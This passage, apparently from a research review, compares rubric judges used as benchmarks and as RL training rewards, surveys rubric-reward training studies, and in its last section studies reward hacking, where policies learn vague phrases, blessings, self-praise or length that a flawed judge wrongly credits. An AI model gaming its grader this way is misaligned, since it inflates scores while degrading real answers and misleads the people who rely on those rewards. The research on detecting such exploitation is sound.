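The same rubric, judge and scoring formula can produce either a benchmark score or a training reward. A benchmark averages the scores over many prompts and does not change the model. In training, each score helps determine which responses the policy will write more often. Judge errors that barely affect a benchmark can therefore spoil a reward, and a criterion that is valuable in one may be useless in the other.

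### Judge errors

Suppose a judge gets a random 10 percent of its verdicts wrong. Over the 1,559 criteria in the public ComplexConstraints benchmark, chance typically moves a model's score by less than one point. The errors also pull every model's score toward 50 percent, but on average they don't change the order of the models. On a single response with 19 criteria, the median for ComplexConstraints, chance typically moves the score by about seven points. This matters in training because GRPO learns only from differences between replies to the same prompt, and the real difference between two replies may be smaller than seven points.

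Random errors like these mostly slow training down. *RAR^2* (2026), a study of unreliable rubric rewards, has the judge assess each criterion several times and drops the criteria whose verdicts vary too much. This improved the trained policies and the reward's agreement with expert assessments.

Repeating the verdict doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Suppose the judge always accepts "get help right away" as advice to call an ambulance, and 3 percent of a model's replies use that phrase without mentioning an ambulance. On a benchmark, the mistake adds three points to the model's pass rate on one criterion. Other models probably use the phrase about as often, so the ranking hardly changes. In training, those replies earn more reward than replies that don't tell the user to get help, so the phrase can become more common and the error can grow. *RubricCraft* (2026), a paper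 on writing better criteria, warns that using a rubric as a reward also trains the policy toward the rubric's defects. Before turning a benchmark rubric into a reward, developers could run a check described in *MetaRubric* (2026), which removes the evidence a criterion requires from a response and tests whether the judge still gives credit.

### Totals and differences

A benchmark's total scores need to be comparable across models, so every model should face the same prompts and the same standard. A reward only has to separate one policy's responses to the same prompt. Yazdani and colleagues point out that the points experts assign to a criterion don't measure how well it separates those responses.

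HealthBench's consensus criteria would make a poor reward for a strong policy, but they are a useful benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores between 94.4 and 96.3 on these criteria for five successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so a fall to 85 would indicate that a new model had lost a basic ability.

Training and benchmarks also differ in how prompts are chosen. The KMed team at the South Korean company NAVER trained a medical model, KMed-31B, partly on exam questions. According to its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the team dropped every multiple-choice question that its starting model, Gemma 4 31B, answered correctly in all or none of 10 attempts. This makes sense for training because such questions would rarely produce differences to learn from. In a benchmark, the same filter would make the test depend on what one model happened to know, making comparisons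 with other models unfair.

Developers also run benchmarks far less often than they compute training rewards. Grading one set of answers to the public ComplexConstraints prompts takes 1,559 verdicts, while a single medical training step in the study by Yazdani and colleagues took almost five times as many. Developers can therefore use a stronger judge and repeated grading for a benchmark. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical models, averaged 4,200 grades for each model, eight for each of HealthBench Professional's 525 tasks. Developers can also read the responses behind a strange benchmark score before acting on it, whereas a strange reward changes the policy before anyone has looked at the responses.

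### Passing everything or earning partial credit

A strict score counts a response only if it meets every criterion. With 20 criteria, small differences in reliability then have large effects. If failures are independent, the chances are:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

A partial-credit score would put these four models within nine points of each other.

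The public ComplexConstraints leaderboard uses the strict score. In June 2026, Mehta and colleagues reported 40.4 percent for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 38.7, GPT-5.4 at 4.9 and two other models at zero. The prompts average about 21 criteria, so by the same arithmetic, 40.4 percent corresponds to meeting roughly 96 percent of individual criteria, and 4.9 percent to roughly 87. These conversions are rough because one misread instruction can cause several failures at once, but they show how the strict score turns a modest gap between strong models into a wide one. The strict score also matches how people use such work, since a schedule that breaks one important constraint may be useless. Still, 75 tasks are too few to rank the top seven models, which all scored between 33.6 and 40.4 percent.

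The strict score also needs a more accurate judge. If the judge wrongly fails 2 percent of the criteria that responses meet, a perfect response to a 20-criterion prompt will pass only about two thirds of the time. With partial credit, the same errors would lower its score by two points out of 100 on average.

Similar arithmetic supports using partial credit in Surge's training run. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model met 57.9 percent of the criteria on held-out prompts. If failures were independent, it would meet all 20 criteria in about one response in 56,000. The true rate is probably higher, because some prompts are easier than others, but under a strict reward, every response in nearly every group would still have scored zero.

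In evaluation, the drawback of partial credit is that a response can make up for a serious omission by doing well elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues call HealthBench's scoring "compensatory" for this reason. PhysicianBench avoids the problem by requiring a model to pass every checkpoint in a case, but such a strict score doesn't distinguish a minor omission from a dangerous one. Of the four stroke replies, strict scoring would fail both reply B, which leaves out only the optional point about early treatment, and reply C, which recommends aspirin and never mentions an ambulance. A developer comparing medical models would learn more from both scores than from either alone.

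### Correcting a score for length

Partial credit also favors long answers. OpenAI warns that developers can raise such scores artificially by making answers longer, and it now applies a length adjustment like HealthBench Professional's to all its HealthBench results:

adjusted score = raw score − k × (characters − 2,000) / 500

The value of k is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for the original HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, and a shorter one gains points. OpenAI estimated these values by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings, so applying them to other companies' models means assuming that length affects those models' scores similarly.

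Adjusting for answer length can change which model scores higher. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.1 had a higher raw score than GPT-5.2, 64.2 against 60.7, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters and GPT-5.2's averaged 2,645. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5.2 scored 56.8. The KMed team reports a similar reversal on HealthBench Hard. With all three models answering without extended reasoning, KMed-31B had a raw score of 41.9, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (38.6) and Claude Opus 5 (38.3). The adjusted scores were 25.3 for KMed-31B, 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.0 for Claude Opus 5.

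This length correction is reasonable for a benchmark score but would be risky as a reward. On HealthBench Hard, an empty reply would gain 15.7 points for its brevity, not far below the adjusted 18.5 that Gemma 4 31B earned by answering. The benchmark doesn't need to guard against empty replies, because no developer would enter a model that says nothing. But a policy trained on the adjusted score could raise its reward on hard prompts by writing almost nothing. To discourage long answers in training, a developer would do better to penalize only the length beyond some limit.

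### How a benchmark loses its independence

A benchmark is most informative when training has not rewarded the policy for doing well on it. It loses some of that independence whenever training and testing share material.

A random split of one dataset keeps the test prompts out of training, but training can still reward some of the same criteria that the test uses. *RAR^2* divided three public benchmarks, including HealthBench, into training and test prompts, and Gunjal and colleagues trained on part of HealthBench in some of their experiments. When HealthBench is split, the rubrics for both parts come from the same pool of physicians, and its 34 consensus criteria recur across conversations.

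Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on any of its prompts. *Autorubric* describes a small training run in which the average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The same prompts were used to choose which saved version of the policy to keep, so *Autorubric* cautions that the result is not an independent test. The KMed team notes that the developers of Cura 1T, a trillion-parameter medical model, went further, using feedback from HealthBench to refine their training data and to choose between versions of the model. This makes its HealthBench scores weaker evidence of how the model would perform in new conversations.

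Gunjal and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to supply the rewards and to grade the trained policies on HealthBench. If training had taught a policy to write things that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credits, the policy's HealthBench score would have risen as if it had improved. Their other main test, GPQA-Diamond, was less exposed to this problem because it consists of multiple-choice science questions answered with an option letter. Their best rubric reward raised scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, relative to a reward from a judge that had no rubric. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but harder to attribute to GPT-4o-mini's grading errors.

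A company that designs both a model and its test can build the same idea of a good answer into both. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* raises this concern about HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI created and used to compare its own models with others. OpenAI points to outside evaluations in which its models also rank at the top.

The rubric format is the hardest thing to keep separate between training and testing. In the KMed project, the training and test prompts came from different sources. A language model wrote the training rubrics and Gemma 4 applied them. The team trained one version of its model on a weighted sum of Gemma 4's verdicts and another on its overall rating. The HealthBench tests used physicians' rubrics, with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

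| Reward in training | HealthBench Hard, raw | HealthBench Hard, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, raw | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| Overall rating | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

The weighted sum had higher raw scores on both tests but much lower adjusted ones, because its answers grew to about twice the length. The gap between its raw and adjusted scores on HealthBench Hard implies an average of about 8,700 characters. The averages OpenAI reports for its own models are all below 5,000, so the adjustment may be too severe at this length and the 3.8 shouldn't be taken literally. But the raw scores clearly did not reflect a large change in the answers. The training and test rubrics had different authors, but both gave more credit to answers that covered more points. The KMed team chose the overall rating for its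 final model.

### A sound way to test the result

Developers should test a trained policy on prompts they did not use for training or for choosing which version to keep. Ideally, different people should write those prompts and their rubrics. The test judge should come from a different model family than the training judge, because related models may well make the same mistakes. Reporting answer length alongside the score would expose cases like the one above.

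All of this still relies on rubrics, so developers also need a test that doesn't use them. Multiple-choice exams are inexpensive to run, and their scores are hard to inflate with extra text. KMed-31B in its reasoning mode scored 27.7 points higher than its starting model on HealthBench Hard, while its scores on four medical exams changed by less than 0.3 points. The stable exam scores are good evidence that the training didn't damage its medical knowledge, but they can't show whether its advice became clearer or merely longer. A blind comparison of answers from before and after training tests this more directly, and a judge with no rubric can make many such comparisons at low cost. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such judges sometimes give lower ratings to the responses that a judge with a rubric prefers.

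Experts should make some of these comparisons themselves, on a random sample and without knowing which version wrote which answer. If they prefer the trained policy in 60 of 100 pairs, the true rate could be from about 50 to 70 percent, so a sample of this size will reliably detect only a large improvement. The comparison is still worth doing because a physician who reads 100 replies will notice if the advice to call an ambulance now comes in the tenth paragraph, even if no criterion covers it. The KMed team relied on benchmarks and acknowledges that its results don't show how the model would perform in patient care.

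### Using expert rubrics for both purposes

Expert rubrics are expensive, so developers may want to use them for both evaluation and training. Mehta and colleagues designed ComplexConstraints for both purposes and argue that better measurement and more efficient training justify the expense. Their strongest argument is that a detailed rubric shows which requirements a model misses, so the developer knows what to train. They also argue that there is plenty of room for improvement on prompts that the best models still fail.

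*RubricCraft* objects that a flaw in a benchmark rubric makes a measurement somewhat wrong, but the same flaw in a reward changes the model. Testing that model with the same rubric would then hide the damage. Surge avoids the worst of this by keeping its public prompts separate from its training prompts, though it uses the same procedure to write rubrics for both.

Using the same procedure for both sets is a sensible way to save work, but anything it overlooks will be missing from both. If Surge's rules steer experts away from criteria that are hard to judge, such as whether a letter sounds sincere, a policy's letters could come to sound less sincere without losing points in training or on the held-out prompts. Mehta and colleagues also name GPT-5 mini as the training judge but don't name the judge that graded the held-out prompts. They found smaller improvements on two benchmarks from other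 organizations, but these are better evidence than the larger improvement on Surge's own prompts because those benchmarks have their own rubrics and grading rules.

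## What training on expert rubrics has achieved

In every experiment described here, training on rubric rewards raised the policy's score on new prompts similar to its training prompts. The experiments differ in who wrote the rubrics and in whether evidence other than another rubric's scores confirmed the improvement. Three of the papers come from companies that sell expert data, two from Surge AI and one from Scale AI. A fourth, from Meta, used Surge as its data supplier.

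### Rubrics written by people

Surge's training run on ComplexConstraints used only rubrics that experts wrote by hand. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, on about 900 of the 1,000 training prompts, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, and held out the rest. On the held-out prompts, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 73.9 percent without this training, so Mehta and colleagues conclude that 1,000 examples made up for a sixtyfold difference in size. That conclusion applies only to the skill tested, and the larger model was a version that answers without extended reasoning, which is probably a handicap on prompts with 20 requirements.

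The trained model also improved on two outside benchmarks. On AdvancedIF, Meta's test of complicated instructions, the share of responses that met every criterion rose from 28.2 to 36.6 percent. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, the score rose from 41.1 to 51.2. All the training prompts were single messages, yet some of the largest gains came in conversations. The MultiChallenge score for remembering earlier instructions nearly doubled, from 23.6 to 45.7, while the AdvancedIF score for single messages rose only from 34.1 to 40.1. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether the requirements arrive in one message or over several turns, but haven't tested this.

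They also call AdvancedIF independently authored. However, He, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *AdvancedIF* that they worked with the vendor Surge on the benchmark's prompts and rubrics. Surge therefore supplied both the training material and one of the two outside tests, so MultiChallenge is the better evidence of transfer.

The experiment's main weakness is that it has no control. Mehta and colleagues made one training run and didn't repeat it with machine-written rubrics for the same prompts, so the result shows that these prompts and rubrics work, but not that they work because experts wrote them. Their model gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, compared with the 6.7 points Meta gained with machine-written rubrics, but Meta started from a much larger model that already scored 51.4 percent. Mehta and colleagues call the comparison suggestive. In medicine, Gunjal and colleagues compared the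 two kinds of rubric directly and found that machine-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as rubrics written by physicians.

Surge has also used expert rubrics to train an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built CoreCraft, a simulated computer parts shop with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. The agent has 23 tools for looking up and changing these records. In one task, it has to check whether the parts in an order fit together, notice that the motherboard doesn't fit the case, recommend a different case and work out the new total.

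The policy was GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model far larger than the policies in most rubric studies. It attempted each of 1,000 tasks 16 times, and GPT-5 mini graded the final message of each attempt. After one pass of training on these tasks, GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 36.8 percent of 150 held-out tasks, up from 25.4 percent. GPT-5.1 scored 36.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.5 percent, though presumably neither had been trained on this shop's tasks. GLM 4.6 also improved from 68.7 to 76.1 percent on the retail conversations in another benchmark, τ²-Bench.

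Because the judge graded only the final message, an agent that changed the wrong record could still earn full marks by telling the customer the right thing. The study also has no control. Mehta and colleagues credit the varied tasks, the expert rubrics and the realistic workflows, but they leave testing the removal of each one to future work. GLM 4.6 might have learned much of the same from its 16,000 attempts at using the tools with any reasonable reward.

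The training run in *Autorubric* was much smaller. It used 402 single-message prompts from AdvancedIF, with about seven expert-written criteria each, and kept 81 for validation. Gemini 3 Flash judged the responses of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at a total cost of about $12. When GPT-5.4 mini graded fresh responses from before and after training, the gain on the validation prompts fell from 0.039 to 0.023, which could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Because both the judge and the responses had changed, it isn't clear whether Gemini's grading mistakes contributed to the original gain. The average response became a third shorter after training, so the gain didn't come from longer responses.

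### Rubrics written by models

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. Compared with training on plain ratings, training on rubrics improved scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so a 31 percent improvement would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

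The size of the gain also depends on how closely the training prompts resemble the test. In the six-way comparison that trained on HealthBench prompts, the best rubric reward had a relative gain of 50 percent over plain ratings. Gunjal and colleagues found that applying the same four criteria to every prompt, such as correctness and concision, worked less well than writing rubrics for each prompt. The prompt-specific rubrics had only a small advantage over a judge that compared each response with a reference answer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the judge specific information about the right answer, and less from the checklist format. Scale sells expert data, so it has little reason to favor the finding that machine-written rubrics matched physicians', and its commercial interest is less of a worry here.

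Meta's experiment in *AdvancedIF* falls between the two approaches. Surge's experts wrote the training prompts and several thousand example rubrics. Meta then fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on the examples to write rubrics for the remaining prompts. This raised the match between its criteria and the experts' from an F1 of 0.639 to 0.790. Meta also trained the same model as a judge in two stages. It first trained the model to imitate expert verdicts and explanations on about 5,000 prompts, then rewarded it for agreeing with the experts on about 14,000 more. The first stage produced about two thirds of the judge's improvement. OpenAI's commercially available o3-mini performed about as well as the finished judge without any of this training (an F1 of 0.723 against 0.728).

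The policy was another copy of Maverick, and it was rewarded only when a response met every criterion. Its AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4 to 58.1 percent, and its MultiChallenge score from 37.4 to 40.3. He and colleagues used o3-mini to grade both tests, so the gains don't simply reflect the training judge's mistakes. They report that the fine-tuned judge was harder to fool than one without fine-tuning, but they support this with examples rather than scores from a second training run.

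He et al. also tried partial credit, which reached only 53.6 percent on AdvancedIF. Surge chose partial credit over a strict reward, but the two choices are compatible because the models differed. Maverick already met every criterion about half the time, so a strict reward gave it plenty of successes and failures to learn from. Surge's much smaller model would have had almost no successes under a strict reward. He et al. report an average of 55.7 for a mixture of strict and partial credit, but the three category scores they list average 52.8, so the comparison needs some caution.

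*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Apple that used no expert material. Small models wrote answers of varying quality to 130,000 messages that people had sent to chatbots. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail and turned the list into a weighted checklist. For the message "Translate to Spanish: 'Hello how are you doing?'", the checklist covers whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is a complete and accurate translation.

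The method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), trains the policy with direct preference optimization rather than GRPO, making the better answer of a pair more likely relative to the worse one. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, generated two answers to each message before training began. The large model scored both on every checklist item, with help from small programs for items such as counting letters. The team trained on the 40 percent of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item.

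They then repeated the training with other ways of choosing the better answer:

| What chose the better answer | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a preference network | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge with checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

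InFoBench and FollowBench test detailed instructions, and the other two test general requests. The second and fourth rows are a good controlled comparison because they use the same judge and the same messages. Training without checklists made the model slightly worse, while training with them improved it on all four tests. For general requests, though, training with the preference network gave better results, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The preference network was also better at predicting which of two answers people prefer, which suggests that a judge's accuracy at this is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy.

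Scoring the answers took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors, and training took about three hours. According to the paper's NeurIPS abstract, the method also improved two models outside the Qwen family, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain of all in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory listed in the program of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They used GPT-OSS-120B to turn scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions without seeing the documents, and GPT-OSS-20B graded its answers using both the document and the rubric. Training raised Llama's score on held-out questions from 26.1 to 71.7 percent. A version trained only to imitate answers drawn from the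 same documents scored 41.8 percent.

A 45-point gain in one judge's scores needs outside confirmation, and there is little. The same judge supplied the rewards and graded the test, and nobody compared its scores with a human's or another model's. Its instructions included keywords to look for in a good answer, so the policy may have learned partly to use those keywords. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out score doesn't rule out reward hacking, and that their results come from a single run.

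### Research plans that experts reviewed

Researchers at Meta and several European institutions trained models to plan research projects, and had experts check both the rubrics and the trained model's work (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*). Llama 4 Maverick wrote examples from published papers, each with a research problem the paper had addressed and a list of what a good plan would need. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the best example from each paper and cut its list to ten criteria. The machine learning part of the training data came from 6,872 papers.

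One problem was to automatically improve the documentation of software tools so that language models could use them better. About half of the rubric's criteria restated the request, for example that the process must need no manual work. Others came from the paper's own solution, such as learning by trial and error, so a plan with a different but equally good idea would lose points on them. Still, when experts reviewed the rubrics for 100 machine learning goals, they considered 84 percent of the criteria necessary for a good plan.

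The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the judge was a frozen copy of the same model. Access to the rubric and a summary of the paper's solution gave the judge an advantage over the policy. The judge gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan met it and had none of seven general faults, such as vagueness or needless cost. Plans longer than 750 words received a penalty.

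In tests with a smaller model, this approach raised the share of criteria met from 12.0 to 29.7 percent, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. The share reached only 20.9 percent without the specific rubrics and 19.8 percent without the general faults. Training the model to imitate the summarized solutions lowered the share to 3.4 percent. The summaries were vague, which weakens this as evidence against imitation, but the result agrees with imitation's poor performance in Gunjal and colleagues' medical test.

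For the main evaluation, 25 machine learning specialists compared plans the model wrote before and after training. Three specialists judged the plans for each of the 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time and gave it an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's plan. They found the new plans more rigorous and better at meeting the stated requirements, though usually less practical. No other study in this section asked outside experts to judge the finished work, so this is the best evidence here that a rubric reward can improve something experts care about.

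Goel and colleagues also had three leading models compare the same plans under the same instructions. The models' majority vote agreed with the experts' with a kappa of only 0.297. Goel and colleagues conclude that such judges are noisy on single plans but useful in aggregate. That is true if the errors are random, but averaging would not remove any bias toward elaborate plans that the models might share.

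The experts may not have agreed much with each other either. They were unanimous on 33 goals, 31 times for the trained model and twice against it. If each expert had favored the trained model 70 percent of the time, whatever the goal, we would expect about 34 unanimous votes for it and 3 against. A low kappa may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to judge which of two research plans is better.

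For medical papers and for recent preprints in other fields, the team had only the model judges' scores, which showed relative gains of up to 22 percent. The policy trained on medical papers did better on the preprints than the one trained on preprints. It may have learned general habits of good planning, or habits that model judges score highly, and the judges agree too weakly with experts to show which.

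### Improvement on tests without rubrics

Four of the studies also report scores from exact checks, before and after training:

| Study | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues (CoreCraft) | Toolathlon: long tasks with real software | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| Mehta and colleagues (CoreCraft) | BFCL Parallel: several tool calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| He and colleagues | IFEval: instructions a program can check | 89.9 | 90.0 |
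| Viswanathan and colleagues | IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond: multiple-choice science | 24.2 | 32.3 |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | MATH: competition mathematics | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | GSM8K: school mathematics | 84.5 | 85.4 |

The Toolathlon result is the most convincing. Its 108 tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, which have little to do with selling computer parts, and the test checks whether the agent completed them. After training, GLM 4.6 solved 19 tasks on all three attempts, up from 10. It also averaged 33 steps per task, up from 28, so part of the improvement may come from greater persistence.

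The GPQA-Diamond result is easier to doubt. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and before training, the model scored slightly less than that. Training raised its score from 48 to 64 correct answers out of 198. Some of those 16 extra answers could be luck, and others could come from following the answer format more reliably.

The remaining gains are small. IFEval can't measure much improvement in Maverick, which already scored near the top of the scale. The ComplexConstraints run has no result on a benchmark without rubrics, because AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge both use them.

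### What large developers say about their own training

Meta's two studies in this section and its work on rubrics drawn from published writing all explicitly use rubrics as training rewards. All three are research experiments on existing models, so they don't show that Meta trained any released assistant this way. But the company collected expert grades for roughly 19,000 prompts to build the AdvancedIF judge, which suggests it takes the method seriously. Goel and colleagues cite the team behind the Chinese Kimi models for using prompt-specific rubrics to improve writing.

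OpenAI described using rubrics in training in its work on rule-based rewards for safety. In health, it says that physicians' feedback becomes rubrics, and its GPT-5.5 system card reports HealthBench scores. Those scores are evaluation results and don't show whether similar rubrics supplied rewards during training. OpenAI could have used such rewards without mentioning them in the system card.

Vendors' statements are also limited evidence of what this training has achieved. Surge says it developed CoreCraft for training and evaluating frontier models, but the statement doesn't cover which companies trained on it or what they gained.

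### From small models to large ones

Most of the policies in these experiments had between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and they usually learned from a stronger judge. The 7-billion-parameter model in the checklist study had a teacher ten times its size. Some of the improvement may therefore be knowledge passed down from a larger model, which a developer training the strongest model available couldn't count on. Gunjal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter judge with rubrics trained a policy of the same size almost as well as GPT-4o-mini did. This suggests that the judge may not always need to be stronger than the policy, although stronger models had written those rubrics.

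The research-planning study is closer to the situation of a leading laboratory, because a copy of the model being trained served as its judge. But Claude Sonnet 4 still selected the training examples and helped the team decide when to stop training. Goel and colleagues note that the developer of a frontier model would need human experts for this checking, because no stronger model exists. Training would then keep requiring expert time after the original rubrics were made.

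Rubric rewards have also improved models with hundreds of billions of parameters, including GLM 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The gains may be smaller than for small models. On MultiChallenge, Maverick improved by 2.9 points and Surge's 4-billion-parameter model by 10.1, even though Maverick started from a lower score. The two runs used different prompts, rubrics and rewards, so model size may not explain the difference.

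When Surge tested leading models on CoreCraft in early 2026, the best one met every criterion on only 30.8 percent of tasks.

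## How models exploit a judge's mistakes

A rising reward can mean that the policy is doing better work or that it has found more responses that the judge wrongly credits. The training curve looks the same either way, because it plots the judge's scores, including the mistaken ones.

### From an occasional error to a habit

When a judge accepts "get help right away" as advice to call an ambulance, the phrase can spread quickly. If 3 percent of replies use it at first and each update raises its odds by 10 percent, about a quarter use it after 25 updates and more than three quarters after 50. The rate isn't constant in real training, but the growth still compounds, because a more common phrase appears in more groups of replies, where the next update can reinforce it again.

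When a judge gives vague wording the same point as the correct advice, such as "call an ambulance", the policy gains nothing by learning the correct advice. The damage is probably greatest on criteria that the policy can't yet meet. A small model that doesn't know the right dose of a drug will rarely hit on it by chance, but it can easily write a general sentence about dosing. If the judge accepts that sentence, the policy may soon write it every time, which leaves GRPO with no difference in reward between replies to learn from on that criterion.

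Genuine improvements run out in the same way, so a growing share of the remaining differences in reward may come from the judge's errors.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) put known errors into a judge to observe a model exploiting them. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had one chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They recorded the score and the bonus separately so they could see when the policy began optimizing for the bonus.

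The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to find a feature sooner if good answers already contained it. In health answers from the first 60 steps, phrases of blessing were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and the policy began to exploit that bonus at step 68. The odds of self-praise were 0.57 times as high in good answers as in poor ones, and the policy didn't begin to exploit it until step 460. Wang and colleagues think that in the two runs without hacking, the policy produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

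Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training on the ordinary rubric score raised it to 47.4. Six runs are few for a claim about timing, and most real judges probably don't reward a single phrase this much. But the experiment suggests looking first for errors that reward something the policy already does in its better answers, such as adding detail or a polite closing line.

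### A weak judge and a strong judge

Outside such an experiment, nobody has a clean score to compare with the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI instead used a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel graded the policy's responses on the same rubrics as the training judge, but its grades were never used as rewards.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. Each subject had one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that costs much more to run. The runs had identical settings apart from the judge. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts per subject:

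| Judge | Subject | Agreement | False credit | Missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These are shares of all verdicts. The panel unanimously credited the untrained policy with only about a quarter of the available medical points, so false credit on 10 percent of all verdicts makes up a large part of the credit that GPT-4o-mini gives. A good judge doesn't have to be the largest one available, though. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, agreed with the panel on more than 90 percent of verdicts in both subjects.

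To measure what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy on 300 test prompts after every 25 steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

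If the judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 40 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40 percent. The measure is meant to be conservative, so a criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploitation.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of the policy's newly earned credit that was false rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39 percent and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

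A rising rate could mean that the policy is getting better at fooling the judge, or that real gains are running out, so chance changes in the judge's verdicts make up more of the new credit. The panel's scores help to distinguish between these explanations. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, followed a similar pattern, rising from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200 and falling to 27.7 at step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 on HealthBench and ended at 31.6.

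The policy improved a good deal even when trained with the weak judge. The second half of the run made it worse, which the training reward did not show, but the policy kept most of its earlier gain. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact turning points may differ in a repeat run.

The panel also sometimes disagrees with human experts. On about 3,200 medical verdicts from experts, the panel members had macro F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9, compared with 80.2 for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and 76.3 for the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. The strong judge was about as close to the experts as the panel members were, and the weak judge was only about four points behind. Macro F1 and simple agreement aren't directly comparable, and the experts graded responses from older models. Still, experts might have given some of the credit that counts as exploitation because the panel's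 three similar frontier models rejected it.

### Three patterns of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described in a sentence what had gone wrong in each case. The cases fell into three patterns of similar size, which the stroke question can illustrate:

| Pattern | Share | Criterion: the response... | Reply that wrongly earns credit |
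|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | tells the user to note when the symptoms began and to give that time to the medical team | "Write down when this started." |
| Unstated content read as stated | 34.6% | says that the call is still necessary even though the symptoms are easing | "Call an ambulance now." |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | explains that some stroke treatments work only in the first hours | "A stroke is serious and needs prompt attention." |

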